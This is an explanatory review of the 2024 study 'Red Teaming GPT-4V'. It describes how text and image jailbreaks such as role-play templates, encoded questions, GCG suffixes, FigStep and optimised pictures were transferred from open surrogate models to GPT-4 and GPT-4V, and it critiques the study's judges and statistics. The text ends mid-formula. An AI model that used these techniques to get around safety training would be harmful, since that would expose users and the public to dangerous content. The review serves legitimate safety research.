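# Red Teaming GPT-4V: a 2024 study of how well language models resist text and image jailbreaks

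## What was the study, and what was it meant to find out?

*Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024), by Chen, Han and colleagues, is a study of how well large language models refuse harmful requests when someone tries to trick them with text or images. The researchers put 1,445 harmful questions to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image-reading version GPT-4V, using 32 published attack methods. They found that the two OpenAI models generally resisted better than the nine open models, of which Llama 2 and Qwen-VL-Chat were the most resistant. They also found that image attacks transferred less well between models than text attacks did.

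Anyone can download the weights of an open model, which are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A closed model runs on its maker's servers, and outsiders can only send it inputs and read its outputs. This difference shaped much of the study's design.

### Safety training and jailbreaks

An LLM first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no tendency to withhold anything. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trace harmful and untruthful outputs to the gap between next-token prediction and what developers want, a model that follows instructions and is helpful, truthful and harmless. Developers narrow this gap with further training. In instruction tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement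 learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and developers then train the LLM to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. A model with enough training of both kinds will usually decline a plainly dangerous request.

Models vary widely in how much of this training they have had. Meta put Llama 2 through both kinds. Vicuna is an earlier Meta model further trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, so it learned its refusals from ChatGPT's answers. Qi and colleagues count Vicuna as safety-trained because it can decline harmful instructions, while Chen and colleagues say it had no specific safeguard training, and both descriptions seem fair. Guanaco, another open model in the study, had no filtering for harmful content. Comparing open models with closed ones therefore partly means comparing light safety training with heavy.

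A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) similarly define it as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". They attribute hand-written jailbreaks to two weaknesses. The first is that the model has learned both to do as users ask and to refuse some requests, and an attacker can word a request so that these aims conflict. The second is that safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than general training, so the model may understand a request in code or a less common language without having learned to refuse it.

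Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and it can take quite different forms. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes how outside experts probed the model by hand before its release. Chen and colleagues replayed only attacks that other researchers had already published, which makes the models easier to compare but can miss what a patient attacker would find. Vassilev and colleagues also caution that current evaluations in general can miss vulnerabilities that someone with more time, resources or luck might find.

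### What an image adds

A multimodal large language model (MLLM), also called a vision-language model, takes text and images and answers in text. Most of the open MLLMs in the study consist of an ordinary LLM with an image encoder attached, though Fuyu has no separate encoder and feeds patches of the image into the language model through a single simple layer. MiniGPT-4 does have an encoder. Its developers kept its LLM, Vicuna, frozen and trained a connecting layer that turns the encoder's output into vectors of the sort Vicuna uses for words. Vicuna then processes the image and word vectors as one sequence, in which a 224-by-224-pixel image takes up the space of 32 tokens, according to Qi and colleagues. Vicuna had learned to refuse requests from text conversations, and because its weights stayed frozen, building MiniGPT-4 didn't train it to refuse requests that arrive with images.

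Images therefore give an attacker a second way to attack the model, and in one respect an easier one. Someone editing a prompt has to swap whole tokens, but pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate which slight changes to the pixels make a wanted response more probable. Images also offer far more possible inputs to search. Qi and colleagues calculate that an image of the size above can take about 10 to the power 362,507 forms, whereas 32 tokens from a dictionary of 10,000 words allow 10 to the power 128.

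Qi and colleagues also ran both kinds of attack on the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, with the same objective and the same number of steps. The text attack took roughly 12 times as much computation and still did worse. For requests to abuse particular groups of people, the model produced harmful output in 26.2% of tries with an ordinary picture attached, 58.5% with optimised text, and 78.5% with the most effective optimised picture. A single optimised picture also worked for kinds of request that were not used to create it. They note that no theorem guarantees that images are easier to attack than text, and that better methods for searching over text could close the gap.

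Other attacks through images need no optimisation. A user can put written words into a picture, for example as a screenshot, and a filter that scans only the typed prompt will miss them. OpenAI tested GPT-4V with screenshots of known text jailbreaks, and added a step that reads any text in an incoming image and scores it for harmfulness. A harmless sentence and a harmless picture can also combine into a harmful request, so OpenAI created extra training examples in which pictures replaced some of the words.

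Some of these defences lie outside the model. OpenAI released GPT-4V as a trained model with filters around it, and an outsider who gets a refusal cannot always tell whether it came from the model or a filter. A downloaded open model usually runs without filters unless the user adds them.

### Why attacks on closed models often depend on transfer

Optimising an attack generally requires the model's weights, or at least the exact probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and black-box when the attacker has very little. OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-4 or GPT-4V. An attacker can instead optimise the input on an open model, the surrogate, and then try it on the closed one, the target. The attack transfers if it also succeeds on the target.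 Vassilev and colleagues note that some optimised text strings transfer, and that this makes open models a practical starting point for attacks on closed ones.

It is hard to predict whether a given attack will transfer. Qi and colleagues tested their pictures across three open MLLMs and measured the share of responses with at least one toxic trait. LLaVA, in a version with Llama 2 as its language model, gave such responses to 9.2% of prompts without an attack. A picture optimised on LLaVA itself raised the figure to 52.3%, but one optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised it only to 17.9%. The gap was much smaller on InstructBLIP, which, like MiniGPT-4, has Vicuna as its language model. There, a picture optimised on MiniGPT-4 reached 57.5%, compared with 61.3% for one optimised on InstructBLIP itself. These figures are somewhat high because Qi and colleagues tried several pictures for each pair of models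 and reported the strongest.

The pattern suggests that attacks transfer best between closely related models, though three models are a small sample. Qi and colleagues did not test transfer from open to proprietary models, and wrote only that it could become a practical risk if attackers refined the technique. Chen and colleagues name the transfer of existing jailbreaks as the primary focus of their study. They chose MiniGPT-4 as their surrogate model for image attacks, but nobody could say beforehand how closely it was related to GPT-4V, because OpenAI does not disclose how GPT-4V works.

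Some attacks on closed models need no surrogate. An attacker can write a jailbreak by hand, or use the automated methods that Vassilev and colleagues describe, in which one LLM writes the attacks and a judge scores the results. Both approaches require only the ability to send queries to the target. Of the 32 methods that Chen and colleagues collected, 28 need no surrogate, and 27 of those are hand-written text methods. The other four, two using text and two using images, depend on optimisation and transfer in the strict sense. None of the 32 uses one LLM to attack another.

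### The two gaps

Chen and colleagues gave two reasons for the study. First, researchers had measured earlier attacks on different sets of questions and with different metrics, so nobody could compare the results fairly or reproduce them easily. Qi and colleagues, for example, used two measures in one paper. For one test they wrote 40 harmful instructions and read the responses themselves. For another they took 1,225 prompts from an existing collection and had automatic classifiers score the outputs for toxicity. Other researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the response contained no stock phrase of refusal. A success rate of 60% means something different under each of these rules, and even under one rule it depends on how alarming the questions are and how readily the model answers them without any attack. Chen and colleagues therefore used a single set of questions and the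 same pair of automatic judges for every model.

The second gap, they wrote, was a lack of broad tests of the leading closed models, above all MLLMs such as GPT-4V, and nobody had studied how well image attacks transfer to them. The claim about transfer seems right, but the claim about testing in general needs some qualification, because OpenAI had tested GPT-4V before release. In the company's internal evaluations, 97.2% of the model's responses to requests for illicit advice were refusals after the additional safety training, and the model and its refusal system together refused all of a set of harmful requests presented as screenshots.

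Those results did not answer Chen and colleagues' question, however. OpenAI chose the requests, ran the tests and reported scores only for its own product. It published outside experts' findings under six headings, such as medical advice and disinformation, but none of the headings was jailbreaks. The only multimodal jailbreak test in its list of evaluations was the one with screenshots. OpenAI cited Qi and colleagues' work on optimised images to support a remark about a different attack, which uses written instructions and visual cues inside pictures. It gave no success rate for optimised images against GPT-4V.

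Like Chen and colleagues' study, *Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (2024), published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference that August, compared GPT-4V with open models. It tested 10 open MLLMs and found that they trailed GPT-4V by as much as 31%. Its benchmark covers four aspects of behaviour, including privacy and fairness, so jailbreaks are only a small part of it. It supports the general impression that GPT-4V was ahead of the open models of its day, but provides much less evidence on whether a particular attack transfers.

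### Authors, versions and date

The paper has eight authors. Shuo Chen, Zhen Han, Bailan He and Volker Tresp listed LMU Munich as their affiliation. Chen, He and Zifeng Ding listed Siemens, and Tresp also listed the Munich Center for Machine Learning. Wenqian Yu was at Wuhan University. Philip Torr and Jindong Gu, the corresponding author, were at the University of Oxford.

Chen and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 4 April 2024. Its formal venue was the Workshop on Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), held in Vienna from 7 to 11 May 2024. Oxford's repository entry for *Red teaming GPT-4V* gives 3 March as the date of acceptance and marks the paper as peer reviewed. The entry names only the main conference, which could mislead, since workshop papers usually get a lighter review than conference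 papers. Chen and colleagues posted a second version on 15 December 2024, and the only change they stated was a new link to the code.

The models are older than that revision suggests. The text-only GPT-4 in the study is a preview version that OpenAI released in November 2023, and Chen and colleagues consulted OpenAI's documentation for both of its models on 10 February 2024. The open models date mostly from 2023, and most of them have about seven billion parameters, which was small even then. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerability at one moment, and that the assessment may change as new attacks appear or the model improves. The study's success rates measure how often published attacks worked on models from 2023 and early 2024, not on the systems in use in late 2026.

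## How was the test built?

### The questions

Chen and colleagues took all their questions from five earlier sources and sorted them under 11 usage policies. Two of the sources are large collections written for jailbreak research. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and contains 500 harmful instructions of a kind that most safety-trained models refuse when asked directly. SafeBench comes from *FigStep* (2023), for which Gong, Ran and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 questions on each of 10 topics that AI companies' usage policies forbid, then reviewed the questions by hand. A third source is a list of 40 instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote for their own tests, and a fourth is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4.

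The fifth source, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), contains 10,166 prompts that real users typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna. Lin, Wang and colleagues labelled 7.1% of the prompts toxic and found that 1.75% were jailbreak attempts. If Chen and colleagues included any of those attempts, then some of their baseline questions, which were meant to contain no attack, did contain one.

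Chen and colleagues do not say how many questions came from each source or how they chose them. Using all of Qi and colleagues' list, AdvBench and SafeBench would give 1,040 questions, leaving about 400 from the other two sources. They describe the 1,445 questions as different from one another, but the set may be less varied than that suggests. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), who released the test suite *JailbreakBench* the same spring, complain that many existing datasets contain duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil.

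The table gives the number of questions under each policy. The last column shows whether the policy matches one of the six standard categories of Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that was the study's main judge.

| Policy | Questions | In Llama Guard's standard categories |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | 613 | Yes |
| Violence and hate | 254 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 242 | Yes |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 75 | Yes |
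| Financial advice | 55 | No |
| Regulated or controlled substances | 53 | Yes |
| Health consultation | 52 | No |
| Legal advice | 43 | No |
| Self-harm | 41 | Yes |
| Misinformation | 9 | No |
| Privacy violation | 8 | No |

The questions are spread very unevenly across the policies. Criminal planning accounts for 42% of them, and the top three policies account for 77%. This is probably partly because of how Meta defined its categories. In *Llama Guard* (2023), by Inan, Upasani and colleagues, criminal planning covers crimes that fit no other category, so most of SafeBench's questions on fraud, malware and illegal activities would end up there. Some of SafeBench's 50 privacy questions may have ended up there too, since only eight questions in the merged set are labeled privacy. With eight or nine questions in a category, a single response changes the category's success rate by more than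 10 percentage points, so the dataset can't support conclusions about privacy or misinformation.

The 150 questions on legal, financial and health matters fit poorly with the rest. Most of them probably came from SafeBench, which has exactly 150 questions on the same three subjects. Gong and colleagues included these subjects because usage policies barred models from giving tailored professional advice without a qualified person's review. A model that answers such a question may break its developer's rules without endangering anyone, and a sensible general answer may not break them at all. But an overall success rate gives an answer about someone's investments the same weight as an answer about making a weapon.

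### The models

The five LLMs were GPT-4, Guanaco-7B, Llama2-7B, Vicuna-7B and ChatGLM2-6B, a bilingual Chinese and English model. The six MLLMs were GPT-4V, MiniGPT4-7B, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, CogVLM, Qwen-VL-Chat and Fuyu.

Three of the five open MLLMs (MiniGPT4, LLaVA and CogVLM) use Vicuna-7B as their language model, but their developers added vision differently. According to Gong and colleagues, LLaVA's developers, unlike MiniGPT4's, kept training the language model when they added vision. CogVLM's developers added new image-handling modules to every layer of the language model and trained those. Qwen-VL-Chat uses Qwen-Chat, which its developers had tuned partly on safety data, and Chen and colleagues list no separate language model for Fuyu.

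The paper's description of the setup swaps the names of the two OpenAI models, calling the image-reading version GPT-4 and the text-only version GPT-4V. The paper's model table lists their inputs correctly, and the results make sense only with the usual names. The same description also mentions six open MLLMs, but the table lists five.

Chen and colleagues ask whether images make GPT-4 easier to jailbreak than text does. They ran the text attacks only on GPT-4 and the image attacks only on GPT-4V, so their answer is based on comparing two related products.

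### The attacks

Twenty-seven of the 32 methods are hand-crafted text jailbreaks. Seventeen of these are templates, fixed passages of text into which the attacker inserts the question. Some templates give the model a role to play, and others tell it not to use the language of refusal. The remaining 10 methods transform the question or the answer, for instance by encoding it or removing its vowels. These can fail because a small model is unable to decode the question, so a low success rate for them is weak evidence that a model's safety training worked.

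Two other text methods, GCG and AutoDAN, automatically search for text that makes a surrogate model more likely to begin its answer by complying. GCG adds a suffix to the question and chooses its tokens using the surrogate's gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the output. The suffix usually makes no sense to a human reader. AutoDAN starts with a hand-written template and improves it with a genetic algorithm, which generates many variants and builds on the best ones. Its prompts remain readable, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this helps them transfer between open models. Being readable may also make them easier for OpenAI to block, since they still resemble well-known jailbreaks.

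The remaining three methods use images. FigStep puts the request in an image as text and pairs it with a harmless-looking prompt. Gong and colleagues designed it on the theory that open MLLMs learn to understand text in images without learning to refuse requests made that way.

VisualAdv and ImageHijacks both optimise the pixels of a picture. VisualAdv, developed by Qi and colleagues, makes the model more likely to produce a small set of hateful sentences. ImageHijacks instead makes the model more likely to start by agreeing to the request. Chen and colleagues tried three versions of each method. Two apparently limited how far any pixel could change, and one had no limit.

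Both of these methods leave the harmful question in plain text next to the picture. The target model and any filter in front of it therefore receive the same words as in the baseline test, so the picture alone has to overcome the model's refusal. Chen and colleagues give this as the main reason the optimised images failed on GPT-4V.

### What the attacker could do

The attacker could see the internals of only the surrogate models. GCG and AutoDAN used Guanaco-7B, Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B as surrogates, and GCG also optimised a suffix on Guanaco and Vicuna together. The two optimised image methods used only MiniGPT4-7B as a surrogate.

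This makes the comparison between text and images uneven. GCG had four chances to produce a suffix that transferred to GPT-4, and the combined suffix worked best. The image methods used only MiniGPT4 as a surrogate, and Qi and colleagues' earlier results suggest that the choice of surrogate matters considerably. If optimised images transfer poorly in this study, the cause could be either the images themselves or the use of MiniGPT4.

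Chen and colleagues also tried each optimised attack on its own surrogate model. Those runs measure how strong the attack is when the attacker has full access to the model, but not how well it transfers to other models.

Chen and colleagues prepared each attack in advance and did not adjust it to the target's responses. Chao and colleagues, discussing how to test defences, point out that transferred attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. By the same reasoning, the rates in this study are also lower bounds.

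### The attack success rate

For each combination of model and attack, Chen and colleagues calculated the attack success rate (ASR) as

ASR = [f(r₁) + f(r₂) + … + f(r_N)] / N

where N is the number of queries, r₁ is the response to the first query, and f is the judge. The judge gives 1 to a response that it counts as a successful jailbreak and 0 to any other. With 1,445 queries, each success adds about 0.07 percentage points, although the published percentages imply that some runs used a different number.

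The formula gives every query equal weight, so a model's score depends heavily on how it handles criminal planning and hardly at all on privacy. The formula also does not subtract the baseline. If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the questions when asked plainly and to 12% under attack, its attack success rate is 12%, even though the attack may have added only two points. Chen and colleagues therefore report the baseline for every model, and each success rate needs to be compared with it.

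Everything else depends on f, the judge that decides whether a jailbreak succeeded. Chen and colleagues used two judges and reported Llama Guard's results in the main text and both judges' results in an appendix. The two judges' results often differed by tens of percentage points.

### The refusal-word check

The simpler judge searches the response for about 100 phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot" and "I apologize". If it finds none, it counts the response as a successful jailbreak. Most of the phrases come from the work that introduced GCG and AutoDAN, and Chen and colleagues added others from their own results.

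This check can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain how to make onion soup. If a user asks for a recipe and the model replies that onion soup has a long history and is popular in winter, the check counts the reply as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it contains no recipe. Gibberish would count as a jailbreak too. But if the reply begins "As an easy first step, slice four onions" and continues with a complete recipe, the check counts it as a refusal, because "As an" is on the list of refusal phrases (presumably to catch "As an AI").

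*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of tokens a model generates can also change success rates under this kind of phrase matching by up to 30%. Chen and colleagues do not state their token limit.

Researchers still use the method because it costs nothing and gives the same result every time. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a similar check as its primary measure on about 215,000 responses, alongside an LLM judge.

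### Llama Guard

Llama Guard is a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Meta fine-tuned to classify conversations. Inan and colleagues built a set of 13,997 prompts and responses, labelled by Meta's in-house experts, and trained the model on three quarters of it. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the model's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated.

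This is closer to what a jailbreak study needs, but whether a response is unsafe is different from whether it answers the question. If onion soup were a forbidden category, a reply that only urged everyone to make some could count as unsafe, because Llama Guard's categories cover encouragement as well as practical help. A full recipe in encoded form might count as safe if the classifier could not decode it, which could well happen with attacks that ask for encoded answers.

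Llama Guard should count even a clear answer to a forbidden question as safe if the topic is not on its list of categories. This could affect 167 questions, about 12% of the dataset, because the standard list does not cover the policies they test. Users can add categories to Llama Guard's instructions, and Chen and colleagues may have done so, but the instructions are not in the appendix where the paper says they are. If they kept the standard list, a model could answer every forbidden request for legal or financial advice with little effect on its score.

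Chao and colleagues measured the errors of both kinds of judge and of GPT-4 on 300 prompts and responses. They took the majority view of three experts as correct.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Non-jailbreaks counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-word check | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |

On these figures, the refusal-word check greatly overstates success and Llama Guard greatly understates it. But the size of the errors depends on the responses being judged. In a similar comparison in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), both judges agreed with experts about 80% of the time, and the refusal-word check wrongly counted only 23% of non-jailbreaks as successes. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) had results closer to those of Chao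 and colleagues, with 62% agreement for a keyword judge and 92% for GPT-4. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, found a smaller error for Llama Guard, whose success rates were about 8 percentage points away from those based on human judgment.

Chen and colleagues chose Llama Guard over GPT-4 because it was open, trained on a large body of harmful text, and cheaper to run. They did not compare the two for accuracy, and Chao and colleagues' figures were only just appearing. There is still a reasonable case for the choice. Anyone can rerun the same version of an open judge, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* preferred Llama Guard for that reason and for its low rate of false alarms. GPT-4 would also have been grading its own answers, although Llama Guard is not entirely independent either, since it shares its Llama 2 base with one of the models tested.

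## Which models held up, and against which attacks?

The two OpenAI models rarely gave answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful. The most successful attack worked on 5.06% of questions for GPT-4 and 0.07% for GPT-4V. Each of the nine open models had at least one attack that worked on more than 14%. Most open models were much less resistant than the OpenAI models, but Llama2-7B was close to GPT-4, and which of the two did better depended on the attack and on how the answers were judged.

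### Text attacks

The table gives the highest rate each kind of attack reached on each model, including runs on the surrogate models. Each figure is the highest of four results for GCG, three for AutoDAN, and 27 for the hand-crafted jailbreaks.

| Model | Baseline | GCG | AutoDAN | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 32.72% | 33.67% | 46.90% | 72.53% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10.97% | 37.36% | 57.06% | 64.83% |
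| ChatGLM2-6B | 8.93% | 24.47% | 37.83% | 46.01% |
| Llama2-7B | 0.07% | 0.61% | 11.04% | 26.72% |
| GPT-4 | 0.68% | 2.39% | 0.07% | 5.06% |

AutoDAN was the stronger of the two optimised attacks on every open LLM. Its success rate on Vicuna was 57.06% with Vicuna as the surrogate model and 54.12% with Llama2. On GPT-4, its success rate was lower than with no attack.

Some of GCG's results are odd. The suffix optimised on Guanaco lowered Guanaco's own rate from 32.72% to 25.09%, although almost none of the responses contained a refusal phrase. On Llama2, with full access to the model, GCG's rate was only 0.61%. An attack that barely works on the model it was built for isn't a demanding test of other models, and different settings might have produced a stronger attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG and AutoDAN on Llama 2-7B with 50 questions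 from AdvBench. One of their judges, an LLM that scores how specific and convincing an answer is, counted GCG as successful on 18% of the questions and AutoDAN on none, which reverses the order found in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*.

For all five LLMs, a hand-crafted method had the highest success rate. This is partly because the study tested so many hand-crafted methods, but an attacker can also try many templates, and templates don't require a surrogate model.

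Chen and colleagues call Vicuna the most vulnerable of the open LLMs. That holds for the two optimised attacks, but Guanaco's baseline success rate was three times Vicuna's, and 19 of the 27 hand-crafted methods succeeded more often on Guanaco. They attribute the difference between Vicuna and Llama2 to safety training, which Llama2 had and Vicuna mostly lacked. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A test would need to compare the same model with and without the training, since Vicuna and Llama2 differ in other ways too.

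Red Teaming GPT-4V suggests that AutoDAN may have failed on GPT-4 because OpenAI filtered out prompts that resemble known templates or trained GPT-4 to reject them. The study did not test this explanation, but its other results fit it. Four role-play templates each worked on between 48% and 65% of questions with Vicuna and on none with GPT-4. GPT-4 also used a refusal phrase more often against AutoDAN than when asked plainly, which would be expected if the template itself prompted the refusal.

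### Image attacks

The image table follows the same rule and shows the best of three versions of each optimised attack. Both attacks were optimised on MiniGPT4, so its figures in the last two columns do not measure transfer.

| Model | Baseline | FigStep | VisualAdv | ImageHijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-7B | 9.68% | 35.99% | 35.99% | 52.35% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 17.93% | 25.90% | 16.84% | 17.11% |
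| Fuyu | 8.66% | 34.90% | 6.75% | 6.54% |
| CogVLM | 6.95% | 16.36% | 9.68% | 8.38% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.39% | 14.52% | 2.86% | 2.86% |
| GPT-4V | 0.00% | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.00% |

FigStep, which needs no surrogate model, raised the attack success rate on every open model. The optimised images worked well on MiniGPT4 but hardly at all on the other models, where the largest increase was 2.7 percentage points, on CogVLM. On LLaVA and Fuyu, every version of these images scored below the baseline.

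Chen and colleagues rank Qwen-VL-Chat as the most robust open MLLM and MiniGPT4 as the most vulnerable, and again point to the underlying language models as the reason. Qwen-VL-Chat is built on Qwen-Chat, which had some safety tuning, while MiniGPT4 is built on Vicuna. But LLaVA and CogVLM also use Vicuna, and CogVLM's FigStep score is less than two points above Qwen-VL-Chat's. How developers add vision, or train the model afterwards, may matter as much as which language model they choose.

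MiniGPT4 also came last in large part because it was the surrogate. Under FigStep, the only image attack that treated all the models alike, it was about one point worse than Fuyu. Qwen-VL-Chat's first place is better supported, but its rate rose by 12 points under FigStep, more than LLaVA's or CogVLM's. The share of its responses without a refusal phrase rose from 23.45% to 92.71%, so it had evidently learned to refuse typed questions much better than questions written in a picture.

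Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's resistance mainly to the optimised pictures leaving the harmful question in plain text, but that can't be the whole reason. GCG also leaves the question in plain text, and it still raised GPT-4's jailbreak rate somewhat. GPT-4V also refused FigStep requests, which take the question out of the text. OpenAI had prepared GPT-4V for requests presented as screenshots, which may explain why FigStep failed, but an outsider can't separate the effect of that work from that of general safety training.

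The image experiments also lack a control that pairs the question with an ordinary picture. In the baseline runs, the models apparently received only the question, so we can't tell how much of a change came from the optimised pixels and how much from the presence of any picture.

### How many questions were behind each figure?

The paper reports 1,445 questions, but many of its percentages don't match any whole number of successes out of that total. Vicuna's baseline is 10.97%, but 158 successes out of 1,445 would give 10.93% and 159 would give 11.00%. With 1,467 questions, 161 successes give 10.97%. GPT-4's baseline of 0.68% also fits 10 successes out of 1,467 but can't come from 1,445. All the baseline figures except GPT-4V's fit 1,467. Perhaps the researchers removed 22 questions after running the tests, but the paper doesn't mention it.

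A larger discrepancy affects the OpenAI models. GPT-4's results on the 27 hand-crafted methods, by both judges, are all consistent with a test set of 435 questions. GPT-4V's baseline and four of its six optimised-picture runs are consistent with 439. Each set is about 30% of the full one, perhaps because each query to a closed model costs money. The paper doesn't mention using a subset. If the smaller sets had a different mix of topics, comparing them with the full set would be somewhat unfair to one model or the other.

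Among GPT-4V's remaining runs, the results for FigStep and one VisualAdv run are consistent with sending all 1,467 questions. Another VisualAdv run has a Llama Guard rate of 0.05%. One success would give that rate only if there were at least 1,819 queries, which is more than the number of questions. The rate may be a typing error, or the researchers may have sent some questions twice.

The smaller sets matter most for the zeros. Suppose an attack's true success rate on GPT-4V is p. The chance of seeing no success in 439 independent tries is

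(1 − p)⁴³⁹

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.68%. A result of zero out of 439 therefore rules out a true rate above roughly 0.7%, at 95% confidence. It does not show that the attack never works. GPT-4's baseline happens to be 0.68%, so GPT-4V's zero on plain questions barely distinguishes the two models by Llama Guard's count. With 1,467 questions, a zero would rule out anything above about 0.2%.

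This calculation accounts only for chance in which of many similar questions were tested. It assumes that Llama Guard judged every response correctly, and it does not cover a different attack or a better version of the same one.

### GPT-4 against Llama2

Red Teaming GPT-4V states in its abstract that GPT-4 and GPT-4V are more robust than the open models, but adds in its introduction that Llama2 can sometimes be more robust than GPT-4. The results favor Llama2 more often than "sometimes" suggests. It had a lower attack success rate than GPT-4 at baseline and under all four GCG suffixes. Of the 27 hand-crafted methods, Llama2 did better on 16 and GPT-4 on nine, and they tied on two.

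The count favours Llama2 partly because of the mix of attacks it includes. The 10 methods that transform the question or answer appear, from their names, to be those that use encodings, altered spelling or combinations of techniques. Llama2 did better than GPT-4 on nine of these and tied on the other. Of the 17 templates, GPT-4 did better on nine and Llama2 on seven, and they tied on one.

Llama2 may have led on these methods only because it could not decode the questions. Under the three combined methods, none of its responses contained a refusal phrase, yet Llama Guard found almost nothing harmful in them, so Llama2 probably deserves little credit for robustness there. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) makes the related point that GPT-4 was exposed to harmful requests written in a common text encoding because, unlike GPT-3.5, it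 had learned that encoding.

Some of the remaining differences are tiny. On one template, the rates were 0.07% for Llama2 and 0.23% for GPT-4, which counts as a win for Llama2. But each model gave only one harmful response, Llama2 out of 1,467 questions and GPT-4 out of 435.

GPT-4 clearly did better than Llama2 in the worst case. One role-play template worked on 26.72% of questions with Llama2 and on none with GPT-4. GPT-4's worst result was 5.06%, or 22 responses out of 435, and even allowing for the small sample, its true rate was probably below 8%. Across all 27 methods, the average rate was 1.7% for Llama2 and 1.3% for GPT-4, but without the role-play template Llama2's average falls to 0.8%. The worst case seems a better guide to security than the average because an attacker can choose whichever method works best.

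Llama2's very low baseline also reflects asking each question only once. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B 50 plain requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak and an ordinary randomness setting. No request had succeeded in their main test, which tried each one once. With 100 attempts, their LLM judge found at least one success for half the requests, while an informal check by hand found about 42%. Chen and colleagues' figures are consistent with one response per question, so they can't reveal this weakness in Llama2 or any other model.

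### Do text attacks transfer better than image attacks?

On open models, the evidence suggests that text attacks transfer better than image attacks. Every optimised text attack raised the attack success rate on ChatGLM2 from a baseline of 8.93% to between 13.97% and 37.83%, even though none was optimised on that model. No optimised image came close to that on any model other than MiniGPT4.

Even text attacks transferred unevenly. GCG suffixes from other surrogate models succeeded against Llama2 at most 0.20% of the time, while AutoDAN prompts from Guanaco succeeded 10.84% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute AutoDAN's better transfer to its readable prompts, but they did not test readability separately from the rest of the method, so this explanation is also a guess.

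The evidence on closed models is much weaker. AutoDAN produced one harmful response from GPT-4 across three runs of 1,467 questions, compared with 10 in a single run with no attack. GCG's four suffixes produced 11, 14, 28 and 35 harmful responses. The increase from 10 to 35 is too large to explain by chance in the sample of questions, but GPT-4 still gave a harmful answer less than 3% of the time. So the claim that text attacks transfer better to OpenAI's models depends on GCG, and mostly on two of its four suffixes.

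The image attacks were developed on only one surrogate model. Qi and colleagues had found that such attacks transferred well between two MLLMs built on the language model Vicuna. In this study, MiniGPT4, LLaVA and CogVLM all used Vicuna, yet the images raised the attack success rate by at most a few points on CogVLM and not at all on LLaVA. A shared language model is evidently not enough for strong transfer, though a different surrogate might have done better.

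Chen and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 was no more vulnerable to images than to text. The scores match this conclusion, but GPT-4V was more cautious than GPT-4 even on plain questions, where 9.11% of its responses lacked a refusal phrase, compared with 26.11% for GPT-4. Its low rates under image attack may partly reflect that caution.

### How much depends on the judge?

The two judges give almost opposite results for some models. When Fuyu was asked the questions plainly, the attack success rate was 8.66% by Llama Guard and 99.93% by the refusal-word check. In one GPT-4 run with a template, the rates were 0.00% and 97.24%. Chen and colleagues describe Fuyu as robust against the optimised pictures, but a model that almost never uses a refusal phrase isn't robust in the usual sense. It may have given useless answers, or harmful ones that Llama Guard missed. The paper includes no sample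 responses that would show which.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap and looked into its cause. Attacks that translate the question into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant a response without refusal words, but only 2.7% of the time according to their LLM judge. Of 50 final responses from Vicuna, 31 just translated the request back into English. Something similar could explain why models in Chen and colleagues' study so often responded to encoded questions without refusal phrases, but produced little that Llama Guard classified as harmful. Mu (2026) calls refusal matching a weak proxy for compliance for the same reason in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*.

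Llama Guard sometimes counted more responses as harmful than the refusal-word check did. With the role-play template that worked best on Llama2, Llama Guard counted 26.72% as harmful and the refusal-word check counted 19.90%. At least 100 responses therefore contained a refusal phrase but were still counted as harmful by Llama Guard. Some may have refused and then complied, and others may have contained a listed phrase without refusing.

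Llama Guard's own errors are harder to correct for. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected relation between a measured success rate and the true one:

measured rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

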